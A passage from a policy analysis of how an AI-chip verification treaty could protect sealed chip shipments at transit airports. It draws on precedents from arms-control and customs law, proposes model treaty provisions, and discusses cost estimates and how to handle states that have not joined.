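The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, deals with transit more directly than the IAEA's 1959 agreement. It protects the samples and approved equipment that inspectors carry and exempts them from customs duties. This protection also applies when inspectors pass through other parties' territory, so an inspector changing planes in a third country that has joined the convention should not have to open a sealed sample for customs. Ordinary transport rules still apply to hazardous samples.

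This protection depends on inspectors travelling with the items, because the convention refers to equipment "carried by" them. It does not clearly cover a crate that an inspectorate sends as unaccompanied freight. The same wording in an AI agreement would protect a case of seals and test instruments in an inspector's luggage, but not a pallet of chips on a separate cargo flight.

The inspected state may examine the equipment at the point of entry, but only in the presence of the inspection team and without disrupting the inspection timetable. Officials check that each item matches the description of equipment approved for that type of inspection. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, attaches documents and devices that authenticate the equipment, and the state may exclude anything that lacks them. The organisation must also protect its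 approved equipment against unauthorised alteration.

The convention thus gives the right to examine equipment to the inspected state, which has the most at stake because it can reasonably worry that an instrument might be used for spying. The equipment only passes through an airport in the transit state. With AI chips, however, the transit state may have its own licensing rules to enforce, and an approved list of inspection instruments would not help it do so.

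The 1987 American-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles had stricter checks. Each time inspectors brought equipment into the country, the host's escorts had to examine it in their presence before the team left for the inspection site. The escorts checked that the equipment could not do anything unrelated to the inspection, and they could impound an unsuitable item until the team went home. Later strategic arms treaties, including New START, which expired in February 2026, also provided for equipment checks at the point of entry.

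The 1987 treaty also required equipment left in the host country between inspections to be kept in tamper-proof containers in a secure store. The store had a "dual key" system, so that neither side could reach the equipment alone. A similar store at an airport would help when a chip shipment missed a connection. Customs officers and the verification body's representative would each hold a key, so neither could reach the shipment overnight without the other. The system would fail if the verification body had nobody nearby, because officers facing an emergency would have to break in or wait.

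### From a few trains to thousands of pallets

The nuclear arrangements handle very few shipments. Two deliveries filled the fuel bank, and reactor operators need only occasional fuel shipments, so each shipment can have a named route, a contract and a commander who knows the train is coming. AI servers, however, leave factories continuously, and buyers may change the destination shortly before delivery.

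Escorts could be affordable even at large scale. Suppose a million servers cross borders each year in about 33,000 consignments of 30. If each consignment needed three days of one escort's time, including the return trip, the total would be about 100,000 working days, or 500 escorts working 200 days a year. That is more than the IAEA's entire force of roughly 300 inspectors. But at an assumed $1,000 a day, the escorts would cost $100 million a year, or 0.025 percent of the value of the servers at $400,000 each.

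The number of escorts needed depends heavily on the size of consignments. If the same million servers travelled in groups of three, escorting them all would take about 5,000 people and cost $1 billion. That would still be a quarter of 1 percent of the servers' value, but hiring, training and obtaining visas for 5,000 inspectors would be much harder than paying them. A verification body could reduce the number of inspectors by escorting only consignments that stop in transit states, or by asking sellers to combine small orders before sealing them. It could also station one observer at a busy airport to handle many consignments without flying with any of them.

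Customs officers have a safety reason not to open nuclear cargo casually, and governments already license the few companies that handle it. If inspectors lose confidence in a seal, they can weigh a cylinder of uranium and analyse a sample. Testing is a weaker fallback for AI chips, so chip shipments depend more on the seal, even though customs officers have less reason to leave it intact.

The notice periods also reflect cargo that people plan well in advance:

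| Shipment | Minimum notice | Who informs whom |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA property entering or leaving Kazakhstan for the fuel bank | 90 days for the goods list; 30 days for transport and border points | The IAEA informs Kazakhstan |
| Fuel bank cargo crossing China | Three months | The IAEA informs China through diplomatic channels |
| Nuclear cargo crossing Ukraine | 20 days | The three governments' authorities inform one another |
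| Larger nuclear exports under the standard safeguards agreement | Normally two weeks before packing | The exporting state informs the IAEA |
| AI chips under the draft by Scher and colleagues | 14 days | A party informs the Coalition Technical Body |

Both transit arrangements in the table and Malaysia's permit rule require more notice than the draft AI treaty provides. Three months' notice would seriously hinder companies that sell new processors as fast as they can make them, and would leave expensive hardware idle.

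The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids some of this delay by settling recurring matters once. Each party names its points of entry in advance and gives inspectors multiple-entry or transit visas valid for at least two years. Inspectors have carried out thousands of missions under these standing arrangements. Governments could similarly approve airports, observers and seal types for AI chips before anyone places an order, then ask only for a short notice with the flight number and list of crates.

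## What should a treaty say to keep chips in custody across borders?

Approving airports, observers and seal types in advance would settle who deals with a sealed shipment at a transit hub. A treaty would also have to specify what customs officers there may do. It could forbid them from opening the container, let them keep their ordinary powers but require a report, or let them open it only under certain conditions.

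### Three ways to treat a sealed container

Full inviolability would protect the container like a diplomatic bag, so customs officers could not open it regardless of what they suspected. If every state complied, the verification body could treat any broken seal as a probable violation. The rule is short, leaves little to dispute on site, and doesn't require the verification body to keep staff at every hub.

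Customs services would object that a container nobody may open is ideal for smuggling, and the history of diplomatic bags supports them. The International Law Commission (1989) acknowledged that people had smuggled, or tried to smuggle, currency, drugs, weapons and even human beings in diplomatic bags. In 1987 a UN conference on drug abuse had drawn the Commission's attention to the danger of drugs in the bags. A chip container could be easier to abuse, because a smuggler would need only someone on a private company's loading dock rather than a corrupt diplomat.

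Customs officers from the transit states could help check and seal the container at origin. They would examine the empty container, watch inspectors compare the servers with the packing list, look for anything that should not be there, and add their own seal beside the verification seal. Their colleagues at the hub would then rely on their own service's inspection, whereas under TIR they have to trust another country's officers.

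Sealing at origin is easiest where few factories handle many chips. It is therefore easier for processors, most of which come from Taiwan, than for servers, which companies assemble in several countries. However, Taiwan would be unlikely to admit officers from mainland China. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States, and suggest something similar for AI. The verification body's inspectors could then check shipments for customs services that cannot attend. A video link would be cheaper, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that remote inspections are easier to stage, for instance with AI-generated footage.

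Even after a perfect check at origin, someone might attach a bomb to the container, or a government might receive a convincing tip that the origin inspectors took bribes. If the treaty forbade any opening, the transit state might open the container anyway, as Zimbabwe did when it forced open a British diplomatic shipment. Full inviolability is therefore better suited to the verification body's own seals and instruments than to large amounts of commercial cargo.

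At the other extreme, customs could keep all its ordinary powers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that national customs agencies inspect chip shipments, check them against a central registry, and seize undeclared or blacklisted hardware. An international body would maintain the registry and set standards, but might have no power to enforce them against states. Requiring customs to report each opening would be a small addition. States could join without giving up any control, and officers could help find smuggled chips, which would be useful because only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include measures to detect illegal chip trade.

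The amount of re-inspection this design requires depends on how often officers open containers. In the earlier illustration, a million servers cross borders each year in about 33,000 consignments. If each consignment made two transit stops and officers opened 2 percent at each stop, inspectors would have to re-examine about 1,300 consignments containing 40,000 servers. At 0.1 percent, they would re-examine 66 consignments containing about 2,000 servers. Ordinary powers with a duty to report might therefore be good enough for an agreement that only counts chips, but they would be a poor basis for one that relies on monitoring functions inside the chips, because a retest can't rule out hidden alterations.

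Conditional inspection lets customs look inside a shipment, but only after less intrusive checks and in front of a witness. It is the best default for AI chips because it is the only one of the three designs that lets customs catch a smuggler and also lets the verification body keep continuity of knowledge when a shipment is opened. However, it needs trained observers within reach of each hub, and it gives a hostile government more procedures to exploit for delay. A state that refuses these conditions might still accept a duty to report.

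### Published proposals and inferences

The model wording for each provision below is new. Some of the ideas come from published AI proposals, but most of the transit rules are inferred from precedents outside AI.

| Provision | Idea in published AI proposals | Inference from precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Sealing at origin | Inspectors may observe transfers (Scher and colleagues) | Transit customs attend and add a seal, adapted from TIR |
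| Legal status | Companies may keep ownership of chips (Scher and colleagues) | The verification body has custody, from the IAEA's property rules |
| Notice and licence | 14 days' notice to a technical body (Scher and colleagues); export licences from an international authority (Scher and Thiergart) | A standing transit licence, from chemical inspectors' flights |
| Order of steps | Customs check chips against a registry (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*) | Officers must try less intrusive checks first, from customs practice |
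| Joint opening and return | Not covered | Consular bags, chemical inspections and nuclear trains |
| Emergencies | Verification after an emergency transfer (Scher and colleagues) | Emergency access with a report, from the nuclear fuel bank |
| Resealing and record | Custody records (Scher and Thiergart) | A record of every opening, from TIR |
| Inner container | Tamper-proof server enclosures, still to be designed (Baker and colleagues) | Seals on individual packages, from customs transit rules |
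| Responsibility | The latest holder answers for a diverted chip (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*) | Responsibility passes at a signed handover, from nuclear trains |
| Carriers | Firms document transfers and storage (Scher and Thiergart) | Separate contracts with carriers, from the fuel bank |
| Confidential routes | Not covered | Secrecy about shipment details, from nuclear trains |

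### Before the container leaves

The provision on sealing at origin could read:

> Before sealing a container, the verification body shall invite the customs service of each planned transit state to examine it and watch the loading. Each service may add its own seal. After sealing, a transit state may ask to open the container only because of new information, damage or a discrepancy, or as one of an agreed number of random checks.

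Adding a seal is already normal practice under TIR, which lets officers on the route fit their own beside a foreign one. TIR also lets customs attach photographs, drawings and packing lists to the documents for heavy or bulky goods. A similar file for each chip container could include photographs of the seals and an X-ray image taken on the day of sealing. Without a check at origin, officers at every hub would have only other people's paperwork to rely on, and each would have an equally good reason to look inside the container.

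Limiting the reasons for which customs services can open a sealed shipment gives them an incentive to be present at the factory, because they cannot later demand an opening over a question they could have settled there. Random checks are meant to deter smugglers who know how to avoid suspicion. If a witness attends these checks, the verification body loses little continuity of custody.

The container also needs a clear legal status:

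> The chips remain the property of their owner. The verification body has custody of the container from sealing until release at the destination. No authority of a transit state shall seize or detain the container to satisfy a private claim.

The treaty should protect chips in custody from being held by court order, borrowing from the IAEA's protection for property in its custody. This rule also fits the draft by Scher and colleagues, which does not require governments to take ownership of chips. Without it, a patent holder or an unpaid creditor could ask a court to hold a shipment that customs had already cleared.

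The treaty should specify who can waive this protection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, only the inspectorate's director-general can waive an inspector's immunity from legal proceedings, and must do so expressly. A similar rule would stop a transit state from claiming that an airline clerk had agreed to an unwitnessed search.

The rule on notice has to work for goods that companies sell as fast as they can make them:

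> Within 30 days of joining, each party shall issue a standing licence for verified AI chips to pass through its approved ports and airports. The verification body shall give the transit state 48 hours' notice of each shipment and six hours' notice of a changed flight. The licence binds all of the transit state's authorities and also covers unplanned landings.

The 48-hour period is an assumption that negotiators would have to test against customs' needs. The other periods come from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each party must provide a standing clearance number for special inspection flights within 30 days of joining. The inspectorate must file a flight plan at least six hours before take-off from the last airfield outside the country, and the state must approve it at least three hours before take-off. The fuel bank's transit agreements are a precedent for cargo.

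Without a standing licence, a shipment that changed planes in Malaysia would face the existing 30-day notice period, and an urgent change of route could be illegal. The rule on unplanned landings follows the International Law Commission's draft on diplomatic bags, which would also have required the state where a bag unexpectedly arrived to help it leave promptly and safely.

### From a document check to a joint opening

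The treaty should set the order in which officers examine a suspect container:

> Officers shall first check the documents, then check the seals, and then scan the container. If a specific doubt remains, they shall put it in writing and may ask to open the container jointly with the verification body's representative.

A document check can quickly clear up a clerical error. Avellar and Grunewald describe how an auditor could match an American export licence with the air waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving records. But they rate such checks as low in effectiveness, because people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. Officers therefore need the other steps too. Without a fixed order, an officer in a hurry might cut the seal before reading the papers.

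The next provision sets deadlines for both sides:

> The verification body shall acknowledge a request for a joint opening within one hour, and its representative shall arrive within 12 hours of the request. Until then, officers shall keep the container shut in a secure place. If no representative arrives in time, the officers may open the container alone but shall record the whole examination on video.

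Both periods also have precedents in chemical inspections, where a state must acknowledge notice of an inspection within one hour and help the team reach the site within 12 hours of its arrival in the country. Scher and colleagues also give 12 hours as a possible standard for reaching a monitored chip cluster from an international airport. Without a deadline, the verification body could block a conditional inspection indefinitely by never sending anyone, or an officer could wait only 20 minutes and claim that was long enough.

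Officers also need to know that the representative is genuine. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a defendant in the Super Micro case impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The verification body should therefore send each state the names and credentials of its representatives in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state object to a listed inspector, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and the state can't use it to remove someone from an inspection it already knows about. The same rule in a chip treaty would stop a transit state from rejecting the only available observer at the last minute.

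The observer then has to get through airport security. The International Law Commission suggested a special pass that would let embassy staff collect diplomatic bags on the tarmac. A similar standing pass could save an observer hours. The Commission's draft also left the sender to pay for storage and handling, and a chip treaty would need to specify who pays when a container waits for an observer.

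If the two sides can't agree on an opening, the container goes back:

> If the verification body or the sending state refuses a joint opening, or if they and the transit state cannot agree on how to conduct it, the transit state shall return the container unopened. The verification body shall open it at origin and invite the transit state to attend. This provision does not affect binding duties under United Nations sanctions.

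Under the consular bag rule, a bag that the sender refuses to open is sent back, but the rule doesn't require anyone to inspect it afterward. A guilty sender can therefore take the contraband home and try another route. Opening a returned chip container at its origin would prevent this. Without a rule for deadlocks over inspection, a shipment could wait for weeks, as the Chinese ship *Yinhe* did in 1993.

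A hostile transit state could still abuse this provision by demanding an examination that no owner would accept, such as taking every server apart. The treaty could limit a joint opening to what officers need to resolve the doubt they have stated in writing. If an airport repeatedly forced shipments to return by demanding more than that, the verification body would have good evidence for removing it from the list of approved hubs.

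Some dangers leave no time for any of these steps:

> Officers may act at once if they reasonably believe that fire, explosives or another danger threatens life. They shall open no more than the danger requires and inform the verification body within one hour of acting.

The treaty should allow emergency access without prior approval, followed by a report, as Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA on the nuclear fuel bank does. Firefighters will not wait for an inspector when a backup battery in a server rack starts to smoke, so a treaty without this exception would fail in the first such emergency. But a hostile government could invent a bomb threat as an excuse to look inside. Where time allows, officers should therefore check for explosives with dogs and swabs of the container's exterior before they break a seal.

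A smuggler could also exploit a fire by removing some chips and reporting them as destroyed. Paragraph 7 of Article V in the draft by Scher and colleagues would help because it treats broken chips as functional until the technical body has coordinated certification of their destruction. Inspectors would therefore still have to account for the burnt chips.

### Can a scan damage chips or reveal secrets?

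A cargo X-ray is unlikely to damage AI chips. American food rules limit the dose from high-energy X-ray inspection to 0.5 gray (a unit of absorbed radiation). NASA guidance from 1996 put the typical tolerance of commercial electronics at 20 to 100 gray. On those figures, a chip would reach the low end of that range after 40 scans at the food limit.

The NASA figures are old and do not cover the stacked memory in modern AI chips, so manufacturers should test samples before negotiators agree on a limit. Manufacturers have some relevant experience, because they commonly X-ray chips mounted on circuit boards to check the solder joints underneath.

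A cargo scanner cannot read a chip's design either. It shows details millimetres across, while the finest structures in a chip measure nanometres, about a million times smaller. In 2024 researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged the inside of a commercial processor at a resolution of 4 nanometres, but they needed a synchrotron (a large particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays) and a tiny sample cut from the chip.

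A scan can reveal how many servers a crate holds and how the manufacturer has arranged the boards and cooling. That could interest a competitor if the product is new, or an intelligence service that wants to estimate a data centre's size. Model weights and customer data would not appear in the image, and senders can also keep them out of the container by shipping only new servers with empty storage. The treaty could limit both the dose and the use of the image:

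> Officers may scan the container with X-rays or gamma rays up to an agreed dose. They shall compare the result with the image taken when the container was sealed. They may share either image only with authorities that need it, and shall delete both when the case closes.

The reference image makes scanning more useful because an officer who has two images of the same container only has to look for differences. Without it, more scans would end in a request to open the container. The comparison is imperfect, because scanners vary and a careful smuggler could build a dummy server of about the right density.

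### Inner containers, seals and records

A sealed inner container can preserve the verification body's assurance after officers open the outer one:

> The verification body shall pack the chips in inner containers and put its seal on each one. Officers who open the outer container shall leave each inner container shut unless they have a specific doubt about it.

Customs transit rules already allow seals on individual packages. A container of AI chips might hold ten separately sealed crates, each with three servers. Officers could open the outer doors and search the space between the crates for drugs, weapons or stowaways without touching a server. If they had doubts about one crate, they could open it with the observer present and leave the other nine shut.

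Officers should use the scan to choose which crate to open. If one of the ten contains contraband, opening one at random gives them only a 10 percent chance of finding it.

An ordinary wooden crate is not secure enough, because all six sides must reveal any tampering. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems of AI verification. A shipping crate could be simpler than an enclosure for a running server, since it doesn't need cables or cooling. But inner seals would give false confidence unless rival governments had tried and failed to open such a crate undetected.

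After any opening, the next holder needs a fresh starting point:

> Officers and the representative shall reseal every container they open. They shall sign a record of the reason for the inspection, its times, the people present, the items they touched and the old and new seal numbers. Each shall keep a copy, and customs shall send one to the verification body within one hour.

Unlike TIR, this provision requires customs to send the record to the inspectorate. Without a prompt record, a smuggler could blame customs for a broken seal, and the officers who could disprove the claim might have forgotten the shipment by then. Customs should add its seal beside a new verification seal, because if only customs sealed the container, the inspectorate would have to rely on customs for the rest of the journey.

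### Holders, carriers and secrecy

A provision on responsibility gives each holder a reason to examine the seals before accepting a container:

> Whoever signs for a container is responsible for its seals until the next holder signs for it. A holder who breaks a seal without authority, or lets someone else do so, shall pay the cost of verifying the chips again. The sender is responsible for any contraband that was inside the container when it was sealed.

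*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that making the latest holder responsible for a diverted chip would encourage every company in the chain to detect and discourage diversion. This provision also covers the cost of verifying the chips again, while the agreements on nuclear trains cover only lost cargo.

A chip treaty should avoid TIR's rule for irregularities whose location nobody can establish. Article 37 of the *TIR Convention* (UK Treaty Series, 1983) treats them as having happened in the country that detected them. That may make duties easier to collect, but it would give an official who expected blame for a broken seal a reason not to look for one. TIR is more helpful on undeclared goods, because its financial guarantee covers the duties on everything in the sealed compartment, including goods the sender didn't list.

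Carriers need duties of their own, since they often learn of a problem first:

> Each party shall require carriers to describe the cargo accurately and follow the approved route. Carriers shall tell the verification body within one hour if officers select the container, the route changes or a seal breaks. A carrier does not breach these duties by obeying an officer's order.

A treaty that bound only governments would leave the risk that a carrier's mistakes lead to a seizure. In the Terrex case, the carrier's poor paperwork helped cause the seizure. For the fuel bank, the IAEA needed a transport contract as well as Russia's agreement. The World Customs Organization recommends that customs services require prompt reports of accidents in transit, but those reports go to the authorities, not to an inspectorate.

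The last sentence protects airline staff. Without it, a cargo handler might have to choose between breaking the treaty rules and disobeying a customs officer.

Finally, the parties would have to protect the routes:

> Parties and carriers shall disclose a shipment's route and contents only to people who need that information to transport, inspect or protect the shipment. They shall not publish the route or contents until 30 days after the shipment arrives.

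The agreements on nuclear trains also keep shipment details confidential. If routes leaked, thieves would know where to wait, and a hostile government would know which airport to send a false tip to. But if secrecy makes the papers too vague, a customs officer will want to open the container. A reference number on the air waybill could let the officer on duty look up the certified packing list without showing it to every freight handler.

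*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that an international body could help national customs databases, cloud providers and chip sellers exchange data. Officers could then check a shipment faster, but more people could leak its route. Companies do not need data on one another's shipments, so the body could give each user only the records for its own part of the journey.

### A container flagged at 02:00

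The following example, with invented times, compares ordinary customs law with the proposed provisions. A container of 30 servers lands at a transshipment hub and is due to leave on another aircraft at 08:00. The airline needs it back by 06:30. At 02:00 the customs computer flags it because officers found drugs the previous week in cargo from the same freight forwarder. The container contains no drugs, but a server slipped out of its foam packing during the first flight.

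| Time | Ordinary customs law | Proposed provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Officers hold the container | Officers hold the container and alert the verification body |
| 02:30 | They read the air waybill; the forwarder's office is closed | The body's duty officer has replied and sent the certified packing list |
| 03:00 | They find a seal they don't recognise | They compare the seal with photographs from the sealing; it is intact |
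| 03:30 | They scan the container and can't interpret the image | They compare the scan with the earlier image; one of ten crates looks different |
| 04:00 | They cut the seal and begin to search the crates | They ask for a joint opening; an observer based at the airport sets out |
| 04:30 | They unpack 12 servers and swab them for drugs | Officers and the observer open the outer container; all ten inner seals are intact |
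| 05:00 | They find nothing and repack the servers | Together they open the suspect crate and find the loose server |
| 06:00 | They fit a customs seal and note the search on the transit document | They reseal the crate and the container, and sign the record |
| 08:00 | The container leaves on time | The container leaves on time |

The officers have acted quickly and within ordinary law. But no one from the verification body was there, and the body may not learn of the search until its inspectors find the wrong seal at the destination. The inspectors then have to re-examine all 30 servers, because nobody can prove which ones the officers left alone. The note on the transit document may help, but the World Customs Organization only recommends making one.

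Under the proposed provisions, 27 servers stay behind intact inner seals, and a witness watches officers handle the other three. The verification body keeps continuity of knowledge for the whole shipment, and the buyer learns that one server may need to be checked for damage. If the scan had matched the earlier image, officers could have released the container before 04:00 without breaking a seal.

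This result depends on having an observer at the airport. If the nearest one were nine hours away, they would arrive at 13:00, within the 12-hour limit but five hours after the flight had left. The container might then wait until the next morning. Under ordinary law, the servers would reach the buyer a day earlier but would need a full re-examination.

The cost of that delay is modest. If 30 servers worth $12.2 million lose their value evenly over four years, an idle day costs about $8,400. Keeping one observer on duty around the clock takes three daily shifts, which cost about $1.1 million a year if each observer costs the $1,000 a day assumed earlier for escorts.

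If 33,000 consignments made 66,000 stops a year, split evenly among ten hubs, each hub would handle 6,600 stops. If 2 percent of them led to a joint opening, each hub would have 132 a year. Avoiding a one-day delay each time would save about $1.1 million per hub, roughly the cost of the observers. At 0.1 percent, a hub would have about seven joint openings a year, and the saving would be only about $55,000. Representatives on call within 12 hours would then make more sense, even though some shipments would miss their flights.

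## What if a transit state has not joined the treaty?

None of the proposed provisions would bind a customs officer whose government had not accepted them. Most states might join an agreement led by the United States and China, but a state with a busy cargo hub might not. The verification body would then have to route shipments around the hub, get a promise from its government in some other way, or accept that customs officers there may cut the seal.

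### Why a treaty stops at its members

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty gives a third state (one that has not joined it) neither duties nor rights unless that state agrees. Under Article 35, a third state takes on an obligation only if the parties intend this and the state expressly accepts it in writing. Under Article 36, however, a third state's agreement to receive a right is presumed unless it indicates otherwise.

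If a transit state has not joined the treaty, its customs officers have no obligation under it to leave the verification seal intact. WTO rules on freedom of transit may still bind the state, but they don't prohibit its officers from opening containers.

As a partial solution under Articles 35 and 36, the treaty could also include a short annex on seals that non-members could accept in writing. A hub that didn't want inspectors in its own data centres might still agree to call a witness before opening a container. In return, its officers could attend the sealing at the factory and receive the certified packing list. Under Article 37, the hub could not normally withdraw its acceptance on its own, so the commitment would be harder to revoke than one made in a letter from the head of customs. But the hub could refuse to sign, or ask for a lot in return.

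### Routing through members and flying non-stop

The verification body could approve only routes whose planned stops are all in member states. This needs nobody else's consent, but it leaves fewer flights available and concentrates shipments at fewer airports, so a single policy change would affect more shipments.

Non-stop flights avoid transit airports, but the aircraft's range limits where they can go. A fully loaded Boeing 777 freighter can fly about 9,200 kilometres. Riyadh is about 7,400 kilometres from Taipei, but Los Angeles is about 10,900, so a flight there has to carry less or refuel. Refuelling in Anchorage adds no extra jurisdiction, because Alaska is part of the United States, the destination country.

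States that a flight passes over still have some control over it. Article 5 of the Chicago Convention, the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), allows a non-scheduled flight to cross a member state without prior permission, but that state may require it to land. In practice, many states require permits for charters as well as scheduled flights.

Governments can withdraw overflight permits with almost no warning. In April 2026 Seychelles, Mauritius and Madagascar did so just before Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, was due to fly to Eswatini. Taiwan blamed Chinese economic coercion. China denied it but expressed "high appreciation" for the three countries (Muller, *China hails countries for blocking Taiwan president's flight*, 2026). Lai arrived on 2 May, ten days late (Michigan Public, *Taiwan's Lai lands in Eswatini*, 2026). A government could stop a particular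 chip shipment in the same way, without touching the seal, although a chip shipment is far less provocative than a president's visit and cargo flights leave Taiwan every day.

Emergencies are harder to plan for. In November 1994 the American air force flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995), the first aircraft home flew for 20 hours and refuelled five times in the air. The operation still depended on other governments for overflight, and Russia's cooperation was essential because the route crossed its airspace. Bad weather forced three of the four aircraft to divert to other bases on their way to collect the uranium, so even a carefully planned military flight may not land where it should.

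Commercial freighters can't refuel in the air, and a captain with a fire on board will land at the nearest suitable runway. The verification body can reduce the risk of a diversion to a non-member state by approving only flight plans whose alternate airports are in member states, where possible. It could also put an inspector on the aircraft, since many freighters have a few spare seats. The inspector could ask to watch any search after a diversion, but officers in a non-member state could refuse. Article 25 of the Chicago Convention requires a state to help an aircraft in distress as far as it finds practicable, but does not protect the cargo from inspection.

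### State aircraft and warships

A government could carry the chips itself on warships or military aircraft, which have sovereign immunity that bars other states from searching or seizing them. But the transit state could refuse them entry, because they need permission to enter a foreign port or airport. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention requires special authorisation for a state aircraft even to fly over another state.

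Immunity can also take a long time to enforce. In October 2012 a Ghanaian court, at a creditor's request, stopped the Argentine naval frigate *ARA Libertad* from leaving the port of Tema. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea unanimously ordered the ship's unconditional release and stated that a warship enjoys immunity under general international law (*Tribunal Orders Release of Argentine Frigate "ARA Libertad"*, 2012). By then the frigate was 72 days late in leaving.

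An American reconnaissance aircraft fared worse after it collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001 and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) records that an American admiral immediately claimed sovereign immunity and said China could not board the aircraft. ASIL's *United States Reconnaisance Aircraft Collision with Chinese Jet*, a legal analysis, considers the American claim reasonably strong if the aircraft landed in distress. China nevertheless held the crew for 11 days and gathered a large amount of material from the aircraft, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*. It allowed the aircraft to leave only in pieces, and the fuselage left after 93 days. A transport aircraft carrying servers would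 be less provocative than a reconnaissance aircraft whose collision had killed a Chinese pilot, but the transit state's officials might be just as interested in its cargo.

Customs officials can seize cargo from a military aircraft even when it arrives with permission. In February 2011 Argentine customs seized equipment from an American air force transport that had landed in Buenos Aires for an approved police training exercise. According to MercoPress' *US reveals content of the cargo from US Air Force plane* (2011), the State Department explained that someone had transposed digits in one weapon's serial number, and that medical supplies were undeclared because nobody had declared them for earlier exercises. The US State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2011* (2012) says that training and other police cooperation suffered afterwards. Argentina was the destination, not a transit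 state, but a wrong serial number on a list of servers could lead to a similar seizure at a transit hub.

Warships are also slow, which adds to the cost. Leaving 30 servers idle costs $8,400 a day, so 20 days at sea would cost about $168,000, or 1.4 percent of the servers' value, excluding the cost of the ship. The sending state's forces would also be alone with the cargo throughout the voyage, so the verification body would still need its own seals and probably an inspector on board. State transport therefore suits a few exceptional shipments but not the thousands of pallets in ordinary trade.

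### Separate agreements with hubs

The verification body could also sign a transit agreement with each important hub, as the IAEA did with Russia and China for its nuclear fuel bank. The hub would not have to accept the rest of the AI treaty. The agreement would have to bind the hub's police, courts and security screeners as well as its customs service. Negotiating it would take time, though, and the hub's government could end it later.

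The treaty body needs the legal power to sign an agreement with a non-member hub. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) sets out rules for such agreements, but an organisation's capacity to make them comes from its own rules. Article III of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues creates the Coalition Technical Body but does not expressly grant it this power. The article also gives the United States and China a veto over the body's decisions. Either could block an agreement with a hub whose political alignment it disliked, so negotiators should approve a standard text for all hubs in advance.

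### A Security Council resolution

The United Nations Security Council can bind states that have not joined an AI treaty, because all UN members have agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. A resolution could require every state to accept registered verification seals, call a witness before opening a container, and report any opening. Resolution 1540, which covers items related to weapons of mass destruction, is a partial precedent because it also binds all states.

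A Security Council resolution is politically the hardest option. It needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would remove two possible vetoes and leave three. To impose binding measures, the Council would normally also have to find a threat to international peace, and many governments dislike it making general law for states that had no vote. The resolution would also require states to limit their inspections, unlike the Council's resolutions on North Korean cargo, which call for more.

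A binding rule would also need monitoring and enforcement. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, so the panel closed even though the sanctions stayed in force. A resolution on seals should therefore leave monitoring to the verification body, which would not need the Security Council to renew its mandate. Even then, a customs officer would probably follow national customs law until the government changed it.

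### Making chips conditional on respect for seals

Many hubs want AI chips themselves, so the treaty's members have something to offer. Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging states to join with "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and mention sanctions if stronger incentives are needed. Under their draft, members would already deny chip transfers to non-parties by default, so threatening to withhold chips would add little. Offering a limited supply to a hub that accepts the seal annex would probably work better.

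A transit state that hopes to host servers could have a large incentive to leave the seals on chip shipments intact. Suppose a hub handles 6,600 chip consignments a year and earns $2,000 from each, or $13.2 million in total. If it hopes to host 1,000 servers at $400,000 each, the equipment alone is worth $400 million, about 30 times its annual handling revenue.

A hub that profits from staying outside the treaty is harder to influence. It might attract traders who want to avoid inspectors, or obtain smuggled chips for its own data centres. Treaty members could require that any chips that had passed through the hub be fully re-examined, at the sender's expense, before a data centre could switch them on. However, Article V, paragraph 6 of the GATT generally forbids WTO members to treat goods worse because they passed through another member's territory. A rule requiring re-examination after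 any unexplained broken seal, wherever the break occurred, would be easier to defend and would spare hubs that respected the seals without joining the treaty.

A hub that joins the treaty can still come under pressure. A member that depends on trade with the sender's rival might open a container and claim there was an emergency. The rival might also make a formal legal request. In 2022 the United States asked Argentina to seize a grounded Boeing 747 cargo plane over alleged violations of American export law, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seeks Seizure of Boeing 747 Cargo Plane Grounded in Argentina*. A court order against an aircraft could strand the chips on board, even if nobody suspected the shipment.

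The treaty can address this by restraining whoever applies the pressure:

> No party shall ask or pressure any state to open, detain or turn back a sealed container except through the procedures in this treaty.

This provision would bind the United States and China even if the hub had not joined the treaty, because those two countries would be making the promise. It would be difficult to enforce, since pressure often leaves no public evidence. After the three countries cancelled Lai's flight permits, Global Taiwan Institute's *Coercion at New Heights* (2026) noted that nobody knew what form of coercion Beijing had used. The verification body might therefore have to stop using a hub after repeated openings without proving who was behind them.

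### Cargo leaving Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips are first shipped from Taiwan, which cannot join most treaties. The White House's *Taiwan 123 Agreement*, a US–Taiwan nuclear agreement sent to Congress in 2014, explains that Taiwan's political status prevents it from formally joining multilateral non-proliferation treaties. Scher and colleagues propose following the three-way arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities.

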